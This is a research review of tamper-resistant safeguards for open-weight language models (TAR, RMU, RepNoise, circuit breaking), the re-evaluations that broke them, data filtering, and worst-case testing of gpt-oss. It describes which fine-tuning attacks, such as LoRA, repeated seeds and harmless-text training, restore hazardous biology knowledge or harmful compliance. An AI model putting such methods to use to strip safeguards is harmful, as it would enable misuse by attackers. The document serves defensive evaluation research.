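| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP with RMU, before → after attacks | WMDP with TAR, before → after attacks | General accuracy, no defense → TAR |
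| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

In biology, TAR removed 42.4 points of accuracy, and the average attack restored 7.1 of them, or about 17%. This is a large improvement over earlier methods such as RMU, where the average attack restored about 86% of the lost accuracy.

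The average understates what an attacker could achieve, however, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at about 30% or below, and the other eight raised it above 40%. Two attacks with a learning rate well below those simulated in training reached about 60%. The most successful attack used LoRA, a very common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. It brought accuracy back to about 68%, almost the undefended level. TAR held up better in chemistry and cybersecurity, but the best attacks there still restored about half of the accuracy it had removed.

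"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" acknowledges that TAR is sensitive to the attacks it trains against, and hypothesizes that future work could easily fix this by adding the missing ones. There is some evidence for this from an early version of TAR, which was weak against attacks that combine separate phases of training on harmless and hazardous text. Once the researchers simulated such attacks in training, biology accuracy after these attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This shows that developers can patch a known weakness before release, but it doesn't help with an attack that someone invents afterwards, because nobody can recall the weights.

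General accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with about one point for RMU. The full drop is probably larger, since the measure leaves out the MMLU subjects closest to the restricted one. A biology teacher using the biology model would care most about those subjects.

Much of this drop in general accuracy is adjustable. Reducing the weight on the tamper-resistance loss from 4 to 1 raised the biology model's general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised its post-attack WMDP accuracy from 35.2% to 39.9%. Leaving out the initial safeguard also gave 62.5% general accuracy and barely changed the post-attack result (35.5%), but the model then scored 47.3% on hazardous biology before any tampering. The initial safeguard mainly protects against people who use the model as released, and the simulated attacks during training provide nearly all the tamper resistance.

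### Results on refusal

Zhou ran the refusal experiments, which were less successful. The attacks used in training fine-tuned the model on harmful answers. The tamper-resistance loss came from direct preference optimization, which trains a model to rank one answer above another, here a refusal above a harmful reply. The final tests fine-tuned each model in five ways on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions, then measured attack success on HarmBench. These figures come from the paper's results tables, which differ slightly from its running text.

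| Version of Llama-3-8B | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often with TAR, but nearly two thirds still succeeded. TAR also made the model much worse at ordinary conversation and doubled the number of jailbreaks that worked before any tampering. The authors say that lowering attack success before tampering wasn't a priority, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

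Of these defenses, Representation Rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests, performed best against jailbreaks and worst after fine-tuning. Resistance to jailbreaks evidently does not predict tamper resistance, so a developer has to test for both.

### Admitted limits and corrections

When TAR keeps accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. The attacked model has mostly stopped working, so its score near 25% doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge is gone. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. But honest users who fine-tune the model risk breaking it the same way, so the researchers warn them to keep hazardous text out of their training data.

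Some harmless fine-tuning does work on the TAR biology model. Training it on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But that test used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same low rate at which fine-tuning on hazardous text had brought biology accuracy back to about 60%. It is less clear how the model would respond to harmless fine-tuning at the higher rates where TAR resists attack.

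The authors also note that TAR is expensive to scale to larger models and that they didn't test many kinds of tampering other than fine-tuning. They describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other protections, one that raises the initial cost of misuse but that attackers can eventually get around.

Two errors emerged after the first release. First, a dataset of supposedly harmless text contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. The team cleaned the data and released a new biology model on October 14, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tamper-resistance*, a copy of the project's code page. The second error emerged after Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that results at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the attacker's data. A software library had been overriding the random seeds, so the test attacks used only orderings from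 TAR's training. After the fix, the defense held consistently for about 500 steps but was unpredictable beyond that.

The team weakened its claims accordingly. In the first abstract, they wrote that the safeguards withstood "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning and that tamper resistance was "a tractable problem". In the ICLR version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) wrote "hundreds of steps" and said that progress is possible.

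## The dispute over whether tamper resistance lasts

Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claims after other researchers found that TAR's results depended heavily on chance. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the TAR team's code to repeat three of the team's fine-tuning attacks on the second biology model it had released. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data.

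Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, the same as guessing. In the TAR paper, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts at each attack raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. The published figures were real results that fell within the range of the reruns, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs.

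Qi and colleagues found the same problem in RepNoise, another 2024 defense, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers toward random noise. In two of the settings its developers had tested, the most successful of five attacks left the defended model about as harmful as ordinary Llama 2.

Attacks on both defenses also became more consistent when the critics used a standard training library instead of the developers' own code, and slightly different fine-tuning settings made an attack on TAR succeed reliably. Even without an attack, the first TAR model's score rose from about 25% in the usual test format to above 45% when the critics put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the answers out of its full replies. The second model fixed that weakness.

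The critics were not hostile to the project. Peter Henderson, their last-named author, had led the earlier work on smaller models that TAR adapted, and the critics thanked three of the TAR authors for their feedback. They wanted developers to make narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A safe rated TL-15 is certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks, and a buyer can plan around those limits. A comparable label for the TAR biology model might list resistance to most of the tested kinds of full fine-tuning for about 500 steps, and none to LoRA.

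### How the TAR paper changed

The TAR team accepted much of this, corrected its tests and lowered its claims. The two versions of the paper differ as follows, with accuracy given as WMDP scores before and after the average attack.

| | First version (2024) | ICLR version (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed resistance | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Length of test attacks | Mostly 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
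| Attacks on the biology model | 28 | 26 |
| Biology, TAR | 24.0% → 31.3% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 29.2% → 27.6% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 26.3% → 29.5% | 23.6% → 28.6% |
| Biology, RMU | 31.2% → 57.7% | 31.2% → 64.9% |

The averages barely changed. In biology, the average attack restored 7.3 points of accuracy in the first version and 7.1 in the second, while the claimed durability fell by roughly a factor of ten. Readers could not have told from the average alone that the first claim was wrong.

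The new tests may also have been harder, even though they were shorter. RMU, the older unlearning method, did worse against the 500-step attacks than it had against the longer ones. The list of attacks changed as well, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Should average or worst-case results count?

Qi and colleagues distinguish between accidental and deliberate removal of safeguards, which call for different statistics. When someone accidentally removes a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for an ordinary purpose, an average over typical users is informative. For deliberate removal, which TAR and RepNoise were both meant to prevent, the most successful attack matters most.

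An average also depends on which attacks the researchers included. In the first version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology model used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which broke the defense. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28.2%, which would make the defense look successful. With 14 attacks of each type, the average for the same model would be 47.5%.

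Repetition helps the attacker in a similar way. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An attacker can run a benchmark after each attempt to see whether it worked, and five attempts take only five times the resources of one.

Researchers still have good reason to report averages as well as the worst case. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest measuring incremental progress by the number and strength of the attacks a defense survives. Judged only by its worst result, TAR's biology model would look about as weak as RMU, although it resisted far more attacks. For a decision about releasing dangerous capabilities, though, the critics are right that the worst case should count, and even that reflects only the attacks anyone has tried. Researchers found in 2026 that attacks without any fine-tuning can also weaken TAR.

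### Is raising the attacker's cost enough?

Nobody in this dispute now argues that a safeguard can last forever. Qi and colleagues grant that methods like TAR may make attacks harder in some cases. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, writing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Their coauthors include Hendrycks, from the TAR paper, and Henderson, from the re-evaluation. The remaining dispute is over how much difficulty is enough, and what kind.

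Extra training steps are probably a weak barrier to attackers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands. Their longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

They think getting good data could be a more serious obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless. Collecting suitable text for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, though they say nobody knows how much an attack's success depends on the quality of the text. This barrier also exists only if the attacker needs hazardous text.

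Another difficulty is that one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, which is as easy to copy as the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled. Tampering therefore has to be hard enough to deter the most capable person willing to share the modified model. This is probably a bigger problem for refusals than for hazardous knowledge, because many hobbyists want a model that never refuses, but few have a reason to restore its knowledge of virology.

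When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it measured how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, rather than trying to make them last. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, a far stronger opponent than any in the TAR paper. They trained a copy of the model until it refused almost nothing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

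They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. In cybersecurity it did no better than o3. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

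This policy's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on any safeguard surviving, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI's result is a lower bound, since a better attacker might get more out of the model, and the team didn't put rival open models through the same process. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each release only with what is already available, a series of models could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

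The policy also offers no way to release a model that fails the test. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues. They write that developers will then probably need new methods, and cite the TAR paper as one example. So worst-case testing can replace tamper resistance only while open models are weak enough to pass.

### Can developers suppress knowledge, or must a model never learn it?

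Qi and colleagues propose a check on unlearning. If a model has really lost some knowledge, further training on text that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. TAR failed this check when training the second biology model on harmless text, which TAR was supposed to let the model use, largely restored its WMDP score. RepNoise also failed, after training on only 100 harmless examples. The critics suspect that TAR works mainly by making an attacker's fine-tuning go wrong, while the knowledge stays in the weights.

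Tamirisa and colleagues had run a similar test with economics texts and found little or no recovery of the knowledge, so the outcome depends on the text and on how the training is done. But a single failure of the safeguard shows that the knowledge was still there. It also means that an attacker can use harmless text and does not need to collect dangerous text.

The alternative is data filtering, or removing hazardous material before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 biology papers on sensitive subjects. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a second model to check whether suspect documents from the last phase of training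 were really a problem. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models resisted attacks that trained them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of biology text. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the missing knowledge back either, though in the same experiments it quickly undid circuit breaking, the technique behind Representation Rerouting. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability on other subjects.

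This is the strongest evidence so far that it is better never to teach a model something than to suppress it later. O'Brien and colleagues say that filtering held up against more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defenses they compared it with. They left out TAR because they considered it "computationally expensive and delicate", and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency. They add that one of the defenses they did test uses a similar algorithm. These are fair reasons, but nobody in this exchange has compared filtering and TAR directly.

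The two projects also used very different models. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, compared with 70.5% for Llama 3, so it had less knowledge to lose. None of the filtered models had been trained to work as a chatbot.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. A tampered model that climbs to 45% on the ordinary test may have recovered some test-taking habits but little biology. That explanation is much less convincing for the scores above 60% in the reruns of TAR.

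Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information someone gives it. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense in the study held when the attacker combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can already find the right passage gains little from a model that repeats it. That is true of looking up a fact, but it is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search, read and combine hundreds of papers.

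OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. When it trained gpt-oss, the company reused an older filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction in biology data. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. But halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it, because a model can often learn a fact from the remaining copies.

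Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which every developer wants models to keep, while detailed facts about viruses come from a small share of documents and are easier to remove. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defense in cybersecurity as an open problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering can't replace the refusal safeguards that Zhou worked on.

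Filtering also requires training a new model, whereas a developer can apply TAR to one that is already trained.

### What loss of ability is acceptable?

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability mostly with MMLU, where the average loss was about 11 points. Qi and colleagues gave both TAR biology models a wider range of tests before any tampering and found much more damage.

| Test | No defense | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
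| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The models often produced nonsense when they had to write out an answer. MMLU scores probably didn't reflect most of the damage because the test is multiple-choice, and a model can pass by picking the right letter. The last two rows also show that a model trained to forget biology became more likely to answer other harmful requests, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of its refusal training.

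The second model was better than the first on most of these tests but worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used the older model GPT-2 to score the replies, with higher scores meaning less fluent text. The average score was 3.8 for the original Llama, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. Cleaning the training data had made the safeguard stronger, but the safeguard now also affected harmless biology questions.

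Two researchers have since proposed a single score for both safety and ability. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, test a model every 100 steps during an attack, because a defense that fails at step 400 is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both models end up the same. Their tamper resistance integral is:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt, from the start of the attack to its last step

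Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong at step *t*. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The formula multiplies the two, so a high score on one can't make up for a complete loss of the other.

TAR scored lowest of 11 models, at 0.145 in the results table but 0.161 in the text. Llama 3.1 8B, with no special defense, scored 0.316. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which also had no defense against tampering, scored highest at 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully made synthetic training data might be the reason.

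TAR's average safety during the attacks was 0.917, which means the model answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Its average capability, 0.144, was also below the guessing rate for four-option questions. A model can score that low if it has stopped giving usable answers, so the high safety figure is a poor measure of its knowledge.

TAR's developers could reasonably object to this metric. They consider it acceptable for an attack to ruin the model, since a ruined model is no use to the attacker, but the formula counts that as a failure. An undefended model that gets 65% on both hazardous and general questions scores 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, at that step, while TAR's two averages multiply to about 0.13. The metric therefore gives a higher score to a working model with its dangerous knowledge intact than to one that the attack has broken. The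 results are also rough, because each benchmark used only 100 questions.

It would be more useful to report a model's ability before an attack separately from its safety during one, because ability matters to honest users and safety matters to everyone else. TAR does badly on ability. The model it produces solves 5% of grade-school math problems, compared with 74% for the original, so few people would choose it when the original is free to download.
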